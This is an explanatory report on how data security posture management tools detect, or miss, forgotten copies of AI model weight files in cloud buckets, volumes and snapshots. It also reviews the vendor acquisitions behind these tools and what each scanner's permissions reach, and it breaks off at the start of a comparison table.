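# Data security posture management tools for finding forgotten model weight files

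## Forgotten weight files and the tools meant to find sensitive data

Data security posture management (DSPM) software searches an organisation's cloud storage for sensitive data, works out who can access it and reports where the protection is weak. Companies mostly buy it to find misplaced customer records and passwords. AI models can be misplaced too, and for a company that trains its own, a stray copy may be worth more than anything else in storage. DSPM software may not detect one, because its designers had other kinds of data in mind.

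Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training software adjusts billions of these numbers until the model performs well, then saves them in ordinary files on disk. A weight file is any file that stores all or part of a model's weights. A checkpoint is a set of weights saved during or after training, often with the state needed to resume it.

One copy of the weights is enough to run the model. In a study of how AI companies could protect weights from theft, the research organisation RAND (2024) explains that producing weights takes data, algorithms and a great deal of computing power. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights needs only the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and the much smaller amount of computing power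 for inference, which means running the model on new input. RAND thinks they might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. They can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

RAND makes an exception for published models, since guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. The concern is therefore unpublished weights, presumably including private versions that a company has made by further training a public model. RAND also expects the size of frontier models, whose weights run to terabytes, to make unauthorised copying easier to spot. That helps while the data is moving, but much less with finding a copy that an employee made for good reasons two years ago and left in place.

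Copies of weight files get left behind in ordinary ways. A volume, which is a virtual disk attached to a cloud machine, can outlive the machine. According to *Preserve data when an instance is terminated*, in the documentation for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, a data disk attached after launch stays in the account by default when the machine is terminated. Snapshots, which are saved copies of a volume at one moment, are a normal precaution before patching, upgrades and migrations, but the UK Ministry of Justice's *EBS Snapshot Optimisation*, a guide for government developers, warns that they are as easy to forget as to create. A copy in an old bucket, a named container for files (called objects) in cloud storage, can become what IBM's *What is data security posture management (DSPM)?* calls shadow data, because the bucket is outside the controls that cover the original. Download caches also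 grow without anyone managing them. The library that fetches models from the hosting site Hugging Face keeps old files until someone clears them out, and Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* says it normally stores them under long hash strings instead of their original names.

### A 140 GB model in three places

Suppose a company has trained a private model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and stores each one in two bytes. The weights then take up 140 GB. Software that saves large models usually splits the weights across several files, called shards. With 30 shards, each file is about 4.7 GB.

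Real models look much like this. PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct Files*, a page in the documentation of a language-processing library, lists the files of a public 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. The model has 30 shards, 29 of them between 4.3 and 4.7 GB and the last 2.0 GB, along with much smaller files such as an 873-byte configuration file. The shards add up to only about 131 GB, 9 GB less than expected, probably because the listing counts in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger than decimal ones. In decimal units, the total would be roughly 141 GB. Shard 7 shows the same discrepancy. PaddleNLP lists it at 4.3 GB, while Hugging Face's *Llama-3-70B / model-00007-of-00030.safetensors* lists the corresponding shard of an earlier model of the same size at 4.66 GB. Searches for weight files by size should allow for this difference.

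One engineer puts the 30 shards in a bucket so that another team can fetch them. Someone on that team copies them to a data volume on a cloud machine, takes a snapshot of the volume before an upgrade, and some months later shuts the machine down for good, leaving the volume detached. The company now has three untracked copies of the model, in the bucket, the detached volume and the snapshot, totaling 90 weight files and 420 GB.

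A company probably won't discover forgotten weight files through its storage bill. AWS's *Delete unattached Amazon EBS volumes* puts the average price of volume storage at $0.10 per gigabyte per month, whether or not the volume is attached, so a 200 GB volume with room for a 70-billion-parameter model costs around $20 a month. A company that can afford to train such a model is unlikely to investigate so small a charge.

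Even a fairly conscientious clean-up can leave a complete, restorable copy of the model in the account. If the engineer remembers the volume and deletes the 30 files from it, the snapshot still holds them. Deleting the whole volume doesn't remove the snapshot either, according to AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS snapshot*. Even deleting that snapshot may not remove the data, because snapshots are incremental. A second one stores only the blocks that have changed since the first and refers to the first for the rest. If the team took two snapshots while the weights sat unchanged on the disk, both refer to the same 140 GB, and AWS removes that data only after someone has deleted both.

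### What DSPM products were built to find

DSPM became a named product category in 2022, when the analyst firm Gartner included it in its *Hype Cycle for Data Security, 2022*, a report on emerging security technologies and their potential usefulness. Security Today's *Concentric AI Included in Newly Created Data Security Posture Management Category* (2022), which carries a vendor's announcement, quotes Gartner's definition, under which DSPM shows where sensitive data is, who has access to it, how it has been used, and how secure the data store or application is. Gartner also gave the category a benefit rating of "transformational", the highest available according to Laminar, another company that Gartner named as a sample vendor. Concentric AI and Laminar were already selling data security products, so Gartner was naming an existing market, whose later history consists mostly of acquisitions.

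IBM divides data security posture management into discovering data, classifying it, assessing the risks, and fixing them. Most products do this without installing software on each machine, which is called agentless scanning. The customer usually gets an inventory of data stores, with a sensitivity label on each and a finding wherever data is exposed. *Announcing expanded Sensitive Data Protection for Cloud Storage* (Park and Ellis, 2024) describes a typical example from Google Cloud, which profiles each bucket by the kinds of files inside, any sensitive data that is publicly shared, and any that isn't encrypted with keys the customer controls. For the bucket in the example, the ideal entry would be something like "contains model weights, highly sensitive, readable by every employee".

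The exposure finding can be the most urgent part. *AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)*, from the cloud security company Wiz, recounts how Microsoft AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of sensitive data through one misconfigured access token. But software that ranks exposure by sensitivity depends on a classifier, the part of a scanner that identifies what kind of data a file holds.

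The classifiers in these products were developed around personal, health and payment data, plus credentials such as passwords and access keys. Wiz lists personal information, health information and secrets as the data that DSPM tracks, and Park and Ellis mention personal data, financial data and credentials. *Cortex Data Security terminology*, Palo Alto Networks' glossary for one such product, describes the basic unit as the data pattern, which is the structure of a recognisable item such as an email address, a phone number or a credit card number. Related patterns make up a profile. A profile for developer secrets, for instance, might include a token, a cloud access key and a certificate. A "sensitive record" exists when a pattern matches something in a file or a database column.

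This works well for a spreadsheet of customers, but a 4.7 GB shard is nearly all binary numbers, with no names, card numbers or passwords. A classifier that had only the patterns above could scan the whole shard and correctly report no sensitive records, yet fail to detect that the file was a thirtieth of the company's main product. A chance match would hardly help, because the label would be wrong and someone would probably dismiss it.

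The definition of DSPM doesn't exclude model weights, though. Gartner's wording covers sensitive data of any kind. IBM's account includes trade secrets among the sensitivity levels and file, block and object storage among the places to search, so on paper it covers both storage buckets and disk volumes. A vendor could add weights to the data its product recognises, and the product would still be DSPM. The design history of these tools is a reason to expect a gap, but confirming one would require checking how particular products behave.

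AI security posture management (AI-SPM) is a related category of software that inventories an organisation's AI models, services and pipelines and reports their security risks. Wiz includes exposed model weights among those risks. DSPM instead starts from stored data, which it sorts by sensitivity.

### Four stages from a file to a finding

A false negative is a weight file in the organisation that the search misses. Recall is the share of the organisation's weight files that the search reports. If a scan of the example company reports only the 30 shards in the bucket, out of 90 weight files in total, it has 60 false negatives and a recall of one third.

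Palo Alto Networks' glossary has an entry for false positives, where the software wrongly matches data to a pattern, but none for false negatives. The omission is natural, because people who use the product every day are annoyed by the false positives they see on screen but never see the false negatives. An inventory with no weight files looks the same whether the company has none or the scanner missed them all.

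Before a weight file can appear in the results, four things have to happen in order. Written as probabilities:

P(found) = P(storage reached) × P(file examined, given reached) × P(recognised, given examined) × P(reported, given recognised)

"Reached" means the scanner gets readable access to the bucket, volume or snapshot that holds the file. "Examined" means it then obtains information about that particular file that its classifier can use. It usually does this by opening the file and reading some bytes, but a name or size from a listing also counts if the classifier uses it. "Recognised" means the classifier identifies the file as model weights. A label such as "binary" or "unknown" does not count.

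A file can pass every earlier stage and still fail the last one, "reported". Palo Alto Networks distinguishes findings, which the scanner generates as it runs and which may need no action, from issues, which are actionable risks generated by a policy. Its example of a finding is "shadow backups found". A scanner could correctly recognise a shard and record it in a table, but if the company has no policy that turns the record into something a person sees, the formula counts the file as not found.

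Multiplying the four probabilities gives the exact chance of getting through all four stages, even if the stages aren't independent, because each probability already assumes success at the stage before. No probability can exceed 1, so the product can't exceed the smallest of them. If the scanner reaches only one snapshot in ten, it will find at most one in ten of the copies in snapshots, however good its classifier is. Even four stages that each succeed 90% of the time give an overall success rate of only about 66%.

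The odds also differ between copies. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic, and only the chance of reaching the storage varies between rows.

| Copy | Reached | Examined | Recognised | Reported | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.26 |
| Detached volume | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Snapshot | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.03 |

Each copy has 30 files, so expected recall is the simple average of the last column, about 14%. If the vendor shipped a perfect classifier, "recognised" would rise to 1, every figure in the last column would double, and recall would reach 28%. But the chance of finding a file in the snapshot would rise only from about 3% to about 5%. Lifting it above 10% would require better access to snapshots.

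Recall counted by file can understate how useful a scanner is when it opens some files and skips others. A person who gets an alert about shard 7 of 30 will look for the other 29, so a scanner that reports a single shard has in practice found the whole copy. This doesn't help at the first stage, where a scanner that never reads the snapshot misses all 30 shards. Nor would anyone learn from an alert about the bucket that a snapshot exists.

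## How acquisitions built the market

Many of the large vendors that sell DSPM got it by buying startups in 2023 and 2024. Several of the startups were only two or three years old, and the vendors built their scanners into existing products. An acquisition can change the chance of finding a weight file at two of the four stages, because the new owner may have access to storage that the startup never reached and may replace the startup's classifier with its own.

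### The startup deals of 2023 and 2024

IBM announced on 16 May 2023 that it had acquired Polar Security, a two-year-old company. IBM didn't disclose the price, but SiliconANGLE's *IBM buys data security startup Polar Security in reported $60M deal* (2023) cites a TechCrunch report of about $60 million. IBM's stated reason for the deal is closer to the problem of forgotten weights than most. Help Net Security's *IBM acquires Polar Security to address the growing shadow data problem* (2023) reports that the pandemic had pushed companies into the cloud so quickly that they ended up with sensitive data nobody was tracking. Polar's software could find such data without agents, according to CRN's *IBM Acquires Startup Focused On Securing Cloud And SaaS Data* (2023), and IBM planned to add the software to Guardium, its line of data security products.

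Rubrik, which sells backup and ransomware protection, agreed to buy Laminar on 8 August 2023. It wanted to combine recovery, which means restoring data after an attack, with posture, which means knowing beforehand where the data is and who can use it (Rubrik, 2023). Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Dig Security on 31 October and announced on 5 December that the deal had closed. Palo Alto Networks (2023) argued that companies building AI applications would move far more data into the cloud and need help finding the sensitive part of it. The company planned to make Dig's scanner part of Prisma Cloud, its cloud security platform.

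CrowdStrike, best known for software that protects laptops and servers, announced its purchase of Flow Security on 5 March 2024. Flow specialised in tracking data as it moves between applications, and CrowdStrike wanted one platform that would protect data both in storage and in transit (CrowdStrike, 2024). Tenable, which finds software vulnerabilities, agreed to buy Eureka Security on 6 June. SecurityWeek reported a price of nearly $30 million. Tenable wanted to get better at deciding which problems to fix first, since a badly configured server matters more if it exposes sensitive data (Tenable, 2024).

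Three more deals in October 2024 involved data loss prevention (DLP), software that inspects data as people send, upload or copy it and blocks what shouldn't leave. Netskope, which already sold DLP, announced on 15 October that it had bought the DSPM company Dasera for an undisclosed sum. Two days later Cyera, which already sold DSPM, bought the DLP company Trail Security for $162 million, as CRN's *Data Security Consolidation Continues With Acquisitions By Netskope, Cyera* reports. Proofpoint, known for email security, agreed to buy the DSPM startup Normalyze, also for an undisclosed sum. CRN's *10 Key Cybersecurity Startup Acquisitions In 2024* (2024) reports that Proofpoint aims to discover and classify data "at scale" across cloud services and customers' own data centres.

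### Reported prices and disclosed prices

In May 2024 the security blogger ramimac (2024) listed four DSPM acquisitions in *AST and *SPM*, with the prices then circulating. The buyers gave much lower figures for three of them in their financial reports.

| Startup | Reported at the time | Disclosed by the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Laminar | $200–250 million | $105 million initially, $91 million of it in cash |
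| Dig Security | about $400 million | $232 million in cash, about $320 million with options |
| Flow Security | $200–220 million | $96.4 million in cash, $0.5 million in equity awards |

The Laminar figures come from Calcalist's *Cyber unicorn Rubrik files for IPO*. The disclosed price for Dig comes from Calcalist's *Palo Alto windfall*, and the higher figure comes from SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Dig Security for reported $400M* (2023), which took it from TechCrunch. The estimate for Flow comes from Calcalist's *CrowdStrike acquiring cyber startup Flow Security in $200 million deal*, and the disclosed price comes from CrowdStrike's annual report for the year ending January 2025.

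Part of the gap comes from what each side counted. Rubrik's $105 million excludes $23.8 million that it held back to pay Laminar's executives over time. It also excludes stock grants for other employees and Laminar's unspent cash, which went to Laminar's shareholders. Even if Laminar had spent none of the $67 million it had raised, adding that and the $23.8 million to Rubrik's figure would give about $196 million, so the stock grants would have to make up the rest. CrowdStrike's figure also excludes equity that Flow's staff earn only if they stay.

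Not all the early reports were too high. CRN's *Rubrik To Acquire Cloud Data Security Startup Laminar* cited a source who valued the deal at "more than $100 million", which is consistent with Rubrik's filing. Globes' *CrowdStrike in talks to buy Israeli co Flow Security* predicted $60–80 million for Flow, which was too low.

### Bigger purchases in 2025 and 2026

Veeam, a backup vendor like Rubrik, closed its purchase of Securiti in December 2025 for about $1.725 billion. Securiti sells DSPM along with privacy and data governance software. The price was about sixteen times what Rubrik initially paid for Laminar.

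On 28 July 2026 Cyera agreed to buy Oasis Security for $1 billion. Oasis manages non-human identities, the accounts and credentials that AI agents and other software use. Cyera's chief executive, Yotam Segev, said the company plans to combine data and identity in one system so that each agent gets only the data it should have (Palmer, 2026, *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*).

Proofpoint's $6.3 billion agreement to buy Varonis, announced on 15 October 2026, is far larger than the other acquisitions. Varonis is a publicly traded data security company, so its price isn't comparable with those of startups with a few dozen employees. Proofpoint offered $49.75 a share in cash, 52% above the price before the first rumours of a sale, with funding from its owner, the private equity firm Thoma Bravo. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Proofpoint's $6.3B Acquisition Of Varonis* that Proofpoint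 wants to combine the two companies' DSPM, DLP and access controls, particularly to control what AI agents can read and do. The companies expect to close the deal in the first half of 2027, and until then Varonis customers have no combined scanner to evaluate.

### What each kind of buyer could already reach

Backup vendors have an advantage because their software already handles copies of customers' data. If the example company from the previous section backs up its data volume, the backup probably contains all 30 shards, which makes it a fourth copy of the model. A classifier that ran on backups might find the weights there even after someone had deleted them from the live disk.

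A backup product covers only the storage that somebody chose to protect, however, and few people would think to back up a bucket set up for a single transfer between teams. It also doesn't necessarily classify the data it copies. Rubrik promised customers that they would know where all their data lives, but didn't specifically promise to run Laminar's scanner on backups. CRN listed only the three big public clouds and two data warehouses, Snowflake and BigQuery, as supported by Laminar. Forrester's *Rubrik Acquires Laminar* describes backup firms as increasingly concerned with security gaps in production, the systems in everyday use. So Rubrik may have bought Laminar to expand from backups into live data, which would help less with old copies than extending Laminar's scanning to backups.

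Cloud security vendors start with broad access to the customer's cloud account. Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Tenable all sell products that look for weaknesses across machines, permissions and settings. If such a product already copies disks to check for vulnerable software, the customer has granted much of the access needed to scan those disks for data. Adding a classifier could then allow the product to find weight files on them without another round of approvals.

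That helps most with machines still in use. A detached volume runs no software, so there is little reason to prioritize it when scanning for vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike built its platform around an agent, which has a more basic limitation because it can't run on a disk that isn't attached to a machine. Flow's technology might have detected 140 GB moving from the bucket to the data volume on the day of the copy, if it could identify the data, but two years later there would be no movement to detect.

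DLP vendors have the same difficulty with old copies. Their products mostly monitor data in use, as it passes through email, web traffic and employees' computers. Proofpoint scans 2.37 trillion emails a year, according to Alspach, but a 4.7 GB shard is too large to email. A DLP product might well catch an engineer uploading a shard to a personal account, but it has nothing to inspect when the shard sits untouched in a snapshot. DSPM gives these vendors access to stored data. They contribute a large, established set of classifiers, which may determine what the acquired scanner can recognise.

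IBM and Cyera don't fit neatly into any of these groups. IBM already had Guardium, and Cyera was a DSPM company from the start.

### When the buyer's classifier replaces the startup's

Netskope's acquisition of Dasera shows how much a takeover can change a product. Before the deal, Dasera's product concentrated on structured and semi-structured data, according to GIXtools' *Netskope extends data security with Dasera acquisition*. Structured data is organised in tables with rows and columns, while semi-structured data has labelled fields but a looser layout, as in many log files. Dasera looked for both kinds on platforms such as AWS, Azure, Databricks and Snowflake. A model weight shard in a storage bucket is unstructured data, like documents and images, so the original product had little reason to look for one.

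In October 2024, Netskope announced that it was extending the former Dasera scanner to unstructured data stores and data lakes (large pools of files in mixed formats). According to Netskope's current documentation, DSPM takes its file types and data classifiers from the company's DLP product. Whether the scanner can recognise a weight file therefore depends on what the DLP product recognises, which can't be determined from old Dasera documentation or from tests that customers ran before the merger.

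With a shared classifier, if Netskope added weight file detection to its DLP product, the DSPM scanner could use it without separate work. If customers could add a file type or classifier themselves, they would also need to do so only once.

But an omission spreads just as easily, and a company that uses both products loses a cross-check. Suppose two classifiers each have a 50% chance of recognising a particular shard and fail independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. If both products use the same classifier on the same bytes, they succeed or fail together, so the chance stays at 50%, and two clean reports from one vendor may provide no more evidence than one.

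Acquisition announcements don't make clear how often buyers replace a startup's classifier. Palo Alto Networks promised "seamless" integration, and Tenable and CrowdStrike promised "native" integration, but either could mean keeping the original scanner or rewriting most of it. CrowdStrike's accounts give a rough idea of what it valued in Flow. It paid $96.9 million for the company and recorded $13.5 million, about 14% of the price, as developed technology. It recorded $84.0 million as goodwill, which it attributed mainly to Flow's workforce, growth in new markets and the expected gains from combining the businesses. Accounting rules affect these figures, and CrowdStrike evidently planned to use the technology, since it gave it a useful life of six years. Still, a buyer that pays mostly for people and market position has no strong reason to preserve all of the code.

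Cyera did the reverse when it bought Trail, adding DLP technology to a platform that already had a classifier for stored data. In principle, Cyera's DSPM classifier could come to be used for both, and a search for weights might then depend on Cyera's original design rather than Trail's. The Cyera news release that CRN quotes mentions adding "AI-enhanced DLP technology" to the company's platform, but that doesn't show which classifier the combined product will use.

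In October 2024, IBM launched Guardium Data Security Center, which puts DSPM and AI-SPM in one dashboard (IBM, 2024). This could be more useful for finding weights than another set of patterns for personal data, because AI-SPM keeps an inventory of models. If the inventory listed the example company's model and the location of its official copy, a DSPM scanner could look for matching files. But sharing a dashboard doesn't mean the two tools exchange this information.

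### Did anyone buy DSPM to find model weights?

None of the announcements from Rubrik, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Tenable and Netskope mentions model weights. Most mention AI, usually as a reason ordinary sensitive data is spreading. CrowdStrike listed generative AI applications among the places where companies' data now ends up, and Netskope cited customers' rapid adoption of AI tools. Tenable didn't mention AI. When the Dig deal closed, Palo Alto Networks advertised data security for the "Generative AI era", but it focused on data stored in the cloud and didn't mention the models themselves.

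Palo Alto Networks came closest to mentioning model weights in its first announcement of the deal, which listed vector databases among the places where sensitive data collects. These databases store a customer's documents as lists of numbers so that AI systems can search them by meaning. A scanner built to find them won't necessarily recognise a model checkpoint, so listing them doesn't amount to a promise to protect AI models.

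By 2026 the emphasis had moved to AI agents. Cyera's reason for buying Oasis and Proofpoint's for buying Varonis both concern which data an agent may reach and what it does with that data. This is a serious problem, but the focus is on controlling agents' use of data the customer already considers worth protecting. Access controls could incidentally protect a bucket of weights if the software had identified the bucket as sensitive. Neither Palmer's account of the Oasis deal nor Alspach's of the Varonis deal lists finding lost copies of a model among the aims.

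One buyer that year, Anthropic, did have unpublished weights of its own to protect. It agreed on 13 October 2026 to acquire Opaque Systems (Coker, 2026, *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*). Opaque uses hardware protections to let organisations run AI on sensitive data, so it doesn't fit the DSPM category. Anthropic wants the Opaque team to strengthen security controls across its models. Nothing in Coker's report indicates that Anthropic is acquiring the company to search storage for stray copies of weights.

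Vendors can have commercial reasons to buy DSPM companies without any interest in model weights. Ramimac points out that posture management tools are easy to add to an existing platform and quickly fill a gap in a product range, while the startups that make them struggle to compete with big platforms whose own version is good enough. Nearly all of a vendor's customers need to find personal data, and that need alone can justify the purchase. Proofpoint and Varonis expect to serve more than 16,000 enterprise customers between them, and probably only a small fraction have trained a model whose weights would be worth stealing.

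A press release that doesn't mention model weights is only weak evidence that the product can't find them. Vendors often add file types without announcing them, and they write acquisition notices for investors and a broad range of customers, few of whom would ask about checkpoints. But in these deals "AI data security" nearly always refers to the data that goes into an AI system, so it is unwise to assume that a product advertised this way can find weights. A buyer who needs to find the model itself should ask about that separately.

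## Which buckets, volumes and snapshots a scanner can reach

A scanner can find weights only in storage it has permission to read. Vendors publish detailed lists of the permissions their products request, and these often answer questions that the product pages leave open. For the example company, the lists suggest that most scanners could read the bucket and very few would read the old snapshot. It is doubtful whether scanners could read the detached volume.

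### How a scanner gets access

The customer first connects a cloud account, the unit in which a provider groups and bills a customer's resources. A large company may have hundreds. On AWS, the customer connects an account by creating a role in it, which is a set of permissions that someone else's software can temporarily use. Netskope's *Onboard AWS Infrastructure Manually* describes a typical procedure. The customer copies an identifier from Netskope's console, creates a role that Netskope's AWS accounts can use if they present the identifier, and attaches permissions to the role. Several groups of permissions are optional, including the group for scanning volumes. If the customer leaves that group out, the product still works but can't scan the contents of volumes.

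Some products separate listing storage from reading it. Proofpoint's *AWS Permissions* describes a role that can list buckets, databases and machines but can't read business data, and a scanner inside the customer's account that can read it. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Supported assets in Cortex Data Security*, the company's current DSPM product monitors all cloud assets for usage and misconfigurations but classifies data only in listed types of storage. An old snapshot could therefore appear in an inventory, with its size and date, even if no scanner has ever read it.

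Reading encrypted storage may also require permission to use the encryption key. Cortex requests a broad right to decrypt customer data, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Amazon Web Services provider permissions*, though other products request less.

Cloud providers divide their services into regions, each with its own data centres, and a scanner has to search each region separately. Cortex covers every AWS region in a connected account, according to Palo Alto Networks' *AWS security capabilities and deployment planning*. Microsoft's *Support and prerequisites for data security posture management* lists fewer regions for Defender for Cloud, Microsoft's cloud security product. Defender searches buckets in 15 AWS regions but managed databases in 23, so it can check a database in Seoul but not a bucket there. It covers eight Google Cloud regions. Teams sometimes rent graphics processors wherever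 they can get them, so checkpoints could easily end up in a region where the company keeps little else.

A scanner can list the objects in a bucket and read them directly. Disks take more work because the provider's storage service handles numbered blocks of data and has no record of which blocks make up which file. HashiCorp's *Scan Amazon EBS for secrets* describes how Vault Radar, a scanner that looks for passwords and access keys, handles EBS volumes, Amazon's virtual disks. Vault Radar takes a temporary snapshot of the volume, starts a temporary machine, attaches a disk cloned from the snapshot, and deletes all of these after the scan. The machine has to mount the cloned disk before it can go through the folders and open files. Mounting requires interpreting the file system, the structure that records where each file's blocks are.

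A scanner can also read a snapshot without cloning a disk. Tenable's *AWS IAM Role for Agentless Assessment* specifies permission to read a snapshot's blocks directly through Amazon's interface. The scanner still has to interpret the file system, so it faces many of the same obstacles as with a cloned disk.

### Buckets

Buckets are the easiest storage to reach, and every DSPM product discussed here covers them. Amazon Macie, AWS's tool for finding sensitive data, has the narrowest coverage because it reads only S3, Amazon's object storage. AWS's *Supported storage classes and formats* suggests moving data from elsewhere into S3 so that Macie can check it, but a customer can't move a copy nobody remembers. In the example company, Macie could reach only the copy in the bucket, so its recall couldn't exceed one third.

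Macie also skips some S3 storage classes, which are tiers with different prices and speeds. It supports six, but not Glacier Deep Archive, a very cheap tier for rarely needed data, or S3 Express One Zone, a fast tier that uses a special kind of bucket. Either could plausibly hold weights. A team might archive old checkpoints that are large and unused, and keep current ones in the fast tier because training jobs constantly read and write them.

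Macie shows the number and total size of objects in each bucket that it can't analyse. A bucket with 140 GB of such objects might hold forgotten model weights. But the total also includes files in unsupported formats, so a bucket full of video would look much the same.

Scanners can also miss old object versions. With versioning switched on, S3 keeps the previous version when someone overwrites or deletes an object, but Macie retrieves only the latest. If the engineer deletes all 30 shards from the bucket, it looks empty and Macie has nothing to read, but anyone with the right permissions can still recover the shards from their older versions. Proofpoint's scanner has permission to read older versions, though the permission list doesn't show whether a normal scan includes them.

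Defender reads buckets in AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, with some exclusions. In Google Cloud, it covers only the Standard storage class, which leaves out the cheaper tiers where old data tends to go. In AWS, Microsoft says that Defender can't discover data encrypted with a customer-managed key, one that the customer controls instead of the provider. This may be the most serious exclusion for model weights, because a careful company is likely to use its own key for its most valuable data. Google's data profiling tool flags buckets that lack such keys, and a company that applied the same standard in AWS would hide the data it encrypted this way from Defender.

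Customers can also narrow the search. Zscaler's *About Scan Settings* lists a full scan of storage, a scan of new or modified files, and a historical scan that goes back at most 365 days. Neither of the narrower scans is a good way to find a model left in a bucket two years ago. Fortinet's FortiCNAPP lets customers include or exclude individual buckets, and Palo Alto Networks' *How to configure the scanning settings for supported services* describes switches that turn off scanning for whole services in an account. These options can keep costs down, but customers can't safely exclude a forgotten bucket because nobody knows what it contains.

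### Volumes attached to a machine

Support for disks varies more. Cortex classifies data on Amazon's EBS volumes, Azure's managed disks and Google's persistent disks, and Netskope's *DSPM Supported Data Stores* lists the same three. Proofpoint's *Supported Data Stores* includes EBS volumes. Zscaler's *Supported Data Stores and File Types* covers virtual machines and "their associated disks" in AWS and Azure, but only buckets in Google's cloud. Zscaler scans virtual machines only on demand, so someone has to start each scan.

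Defender's search for sensitive data doesn't include disks. Microsoft's separate agentless scan checks machines for vulnerable software, exposed secrets and malware. Both come with the same Defender plan, so a customer could easily assume that the data search covers disks too. According to Microsoft's *Enable agentless machine scanning*, the machine scan covers only machines that are running. On Azure, it accepts at most six disks per machine, and if they total more than 4 TB, it scans only the operating system disk. The disks on a machine used for training could easily exceed 4 TB.

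A scanner can also miss weights on a disk it reads because it is looking for something else. Netskope's *Major New Features* announces daily scans of EBS volumes to find unmanaged databases, such as a MySQL server that an engineer installed without telling anyone. Netskope's *Connecting to EBS Volumes Data Stores* describes the separate step needed to classify ordinary files. The customer picks a volume from the list of discovered stores or enters its ID, and Netskope creates a temporary scanner for it. If nobody had taken that step for the example company's volume, the daily scan could read the disk holding all 30 shards and correctly report that it contained no database.

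Cortex may have a similar dependency. Palo Alto Networks says its DSPM covers EBS, but the permissions to snapshot and copy disks belong to a separate feature, agentless disk scanning, which the company describes as a search for vulnerabilities. The DSPM permissions include nothing comparable for disks, so the data classifier presumably works on copies that the disk scanner makes. In that case, customers who turn on DSPM without agentless disk scanning might get no classification of volumes, and should ask the company before relying on DSPM for this.

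### Detached volumes

HashiCorp's Vault Radar has the clearest documented support for detached volumes. It accepts EBS volumes in either the "in-use" or the "available" state, and an available volume isn't attached to any machine, according to Broadcom's *"Available", "Attached", and "Unattached" meaning in the EBS Volume Report*. Vault Radar is a secrets scanner, so it wouldn't recognise a model. But it shows that detached volumes pose no special technical problem, since a snapshot works the same way whether or not a machine is using the volume.

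The hard part is finding the disk. A scanner can get a list of every volume in the account from the cloud provider, or it can list every machine and look up the disks attached to each. Prisma Cloud's *Agentless Scanning* describes a vulnerability scanner from Palo Alto Networks that starts with machines, listing the hosts in the account and then taking a snapshot of each. Customers can include hosts that aren't running, which would help if the team in the example had only stopped its machine. But the team shut it down permanently, so the scanner can no longer find the volume through the list of hosts. The security company Trend Micro likewise limits its agentless vulnerability scan to EBS volumes attached to machines.

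Among the DSPM products, Cortex has permission to snapshot any volume, attached or not, but its documentation doesn't make clear whether it snapshots detached ones. Netskope describes its access as a way to discover "attached EBS volumes". A customer might be able to enter a detached volume's ID manually, but that only works for volumes the customer already knows about. Proofpoint lists EBS volumes without mentioning their state, and Zscaler mentions only disks that belong to machines.

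A company can list its detached volumes without DSPM. Trend Micro has a configuration check for them and warns that they may hold sensitive data. The check doesn't read the disks, but a person can go through the list and ask who owns each one. Trend Micro also advises backing up a volume before deleting it and recommends snapshots as a much cheaper way to keep the data. A team that followed this advice would delete the detached volume but keep all 30 shards in another snapshot, where a scanner is even less likely to find them.

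### Snapshots that already exist

Scanner documentation usually doesn't show that the tools read old snapshots, even though they routinely take new ones. Cortex's documentation strongly suggests that it doesn't read old ones.

Cortex tags every disk snapshot it takes as managed by Palo Alto Networks. Without that tag, Cortex cannot copy a snapshot or share it with the separate account where the disk scan takes place. Palo Alto Networks says, "Customer-owned snapshots are never shared." Cortex can list the example company's old snapshot and see its details, but the disk-scanning permissions don't let it read the files inside. It therefore cannot reach or find this copy. The restriction is sensible because a scanner that could share any snapshot with an outside account would be dangerous if an attacker controlled it.

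Machine images are a partial exception. An image is a template for starting new machines, and it includes snapshots of their disks. Cortex can copy any image together with those snapshots, and Palo Alto Networks' *VM images assets* says that it scans private images for vulnerabilities and risks but doesn't mention classifying data. The exception wouldn't cover the snapshot in the example, because it holds a single data volume and isn't part of an image.

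Cortex treats database snapshots differently. It searches a customer's existing snapshots of RDS, Amazon's managed database service, for ones to export and scan. A buyer who sees "snapshots" in the list of supported assets could easily think this includes disk snapshots.

The older Prisma Cloud version of Palo Alto Networks' DSPM, which grew out of Dig Security, had broader permissions. According to Prisma Cloud's *AWS Permissions*, it can copy any disk snapshot in the account. But it can decrypt only snapshots that it created, so it cannot scan old encrypted snapshots made by anyone else. It is unclear whether it would scan old unencrypted ones, because it takes its own snapshots to look for databases.

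Netskope and Proofpoint both ask for permissions that would let them create a volume from an existing snapshot. But Netskope's documentation mentions only temporary snapshots, and Proofpoint includes the permission in its policy for vulnerability scans. Neither company lists disk snapshots among the data stores it supports.

Varonis (2026) comes closest to promising what the example company needs. It says its product can find every orphaned snapshot in a customer's AWS environment and check it for sensitive data. But Varonis describes snapshots as records of a database's history, and its example is a deleted database whose snapshots survive. The product may also read snapshots of ordinary disks, but a buyer would want to see it find a plain file in one.

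Scanners can read old snapshots. GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, does so to look for malware in backups. It isn't a DSPM tool and wouldn't report a model, but AWS's *Quotas for Malware Protection for Backup* gives an idea of the practical limits. GuardDuty can read six types of file system (NTFS, XFS, ext2, ext4, FAT and VFAT) and snapshots of up to 2 TB. If a machine image contains more than 40 snapshots, a full scan covers only 40 of them, and an incremental scan skips the image. The example company's 200 GB volume would be well within the limits if it used ext4, a common choice on Linux. But a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 TB, and the extra state in a training checkpoint would push it over the size limit.

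The table compares the products' documented support for classifying data in the four kinds of storage. "Not stated" means the documentation doesn't make clear whether the product supports that kind.

| Product | Buckets | Attached volumes | Detached volumes | Existing disk snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Macie | S3 only, latest versions, six storage classes | No | No | No |
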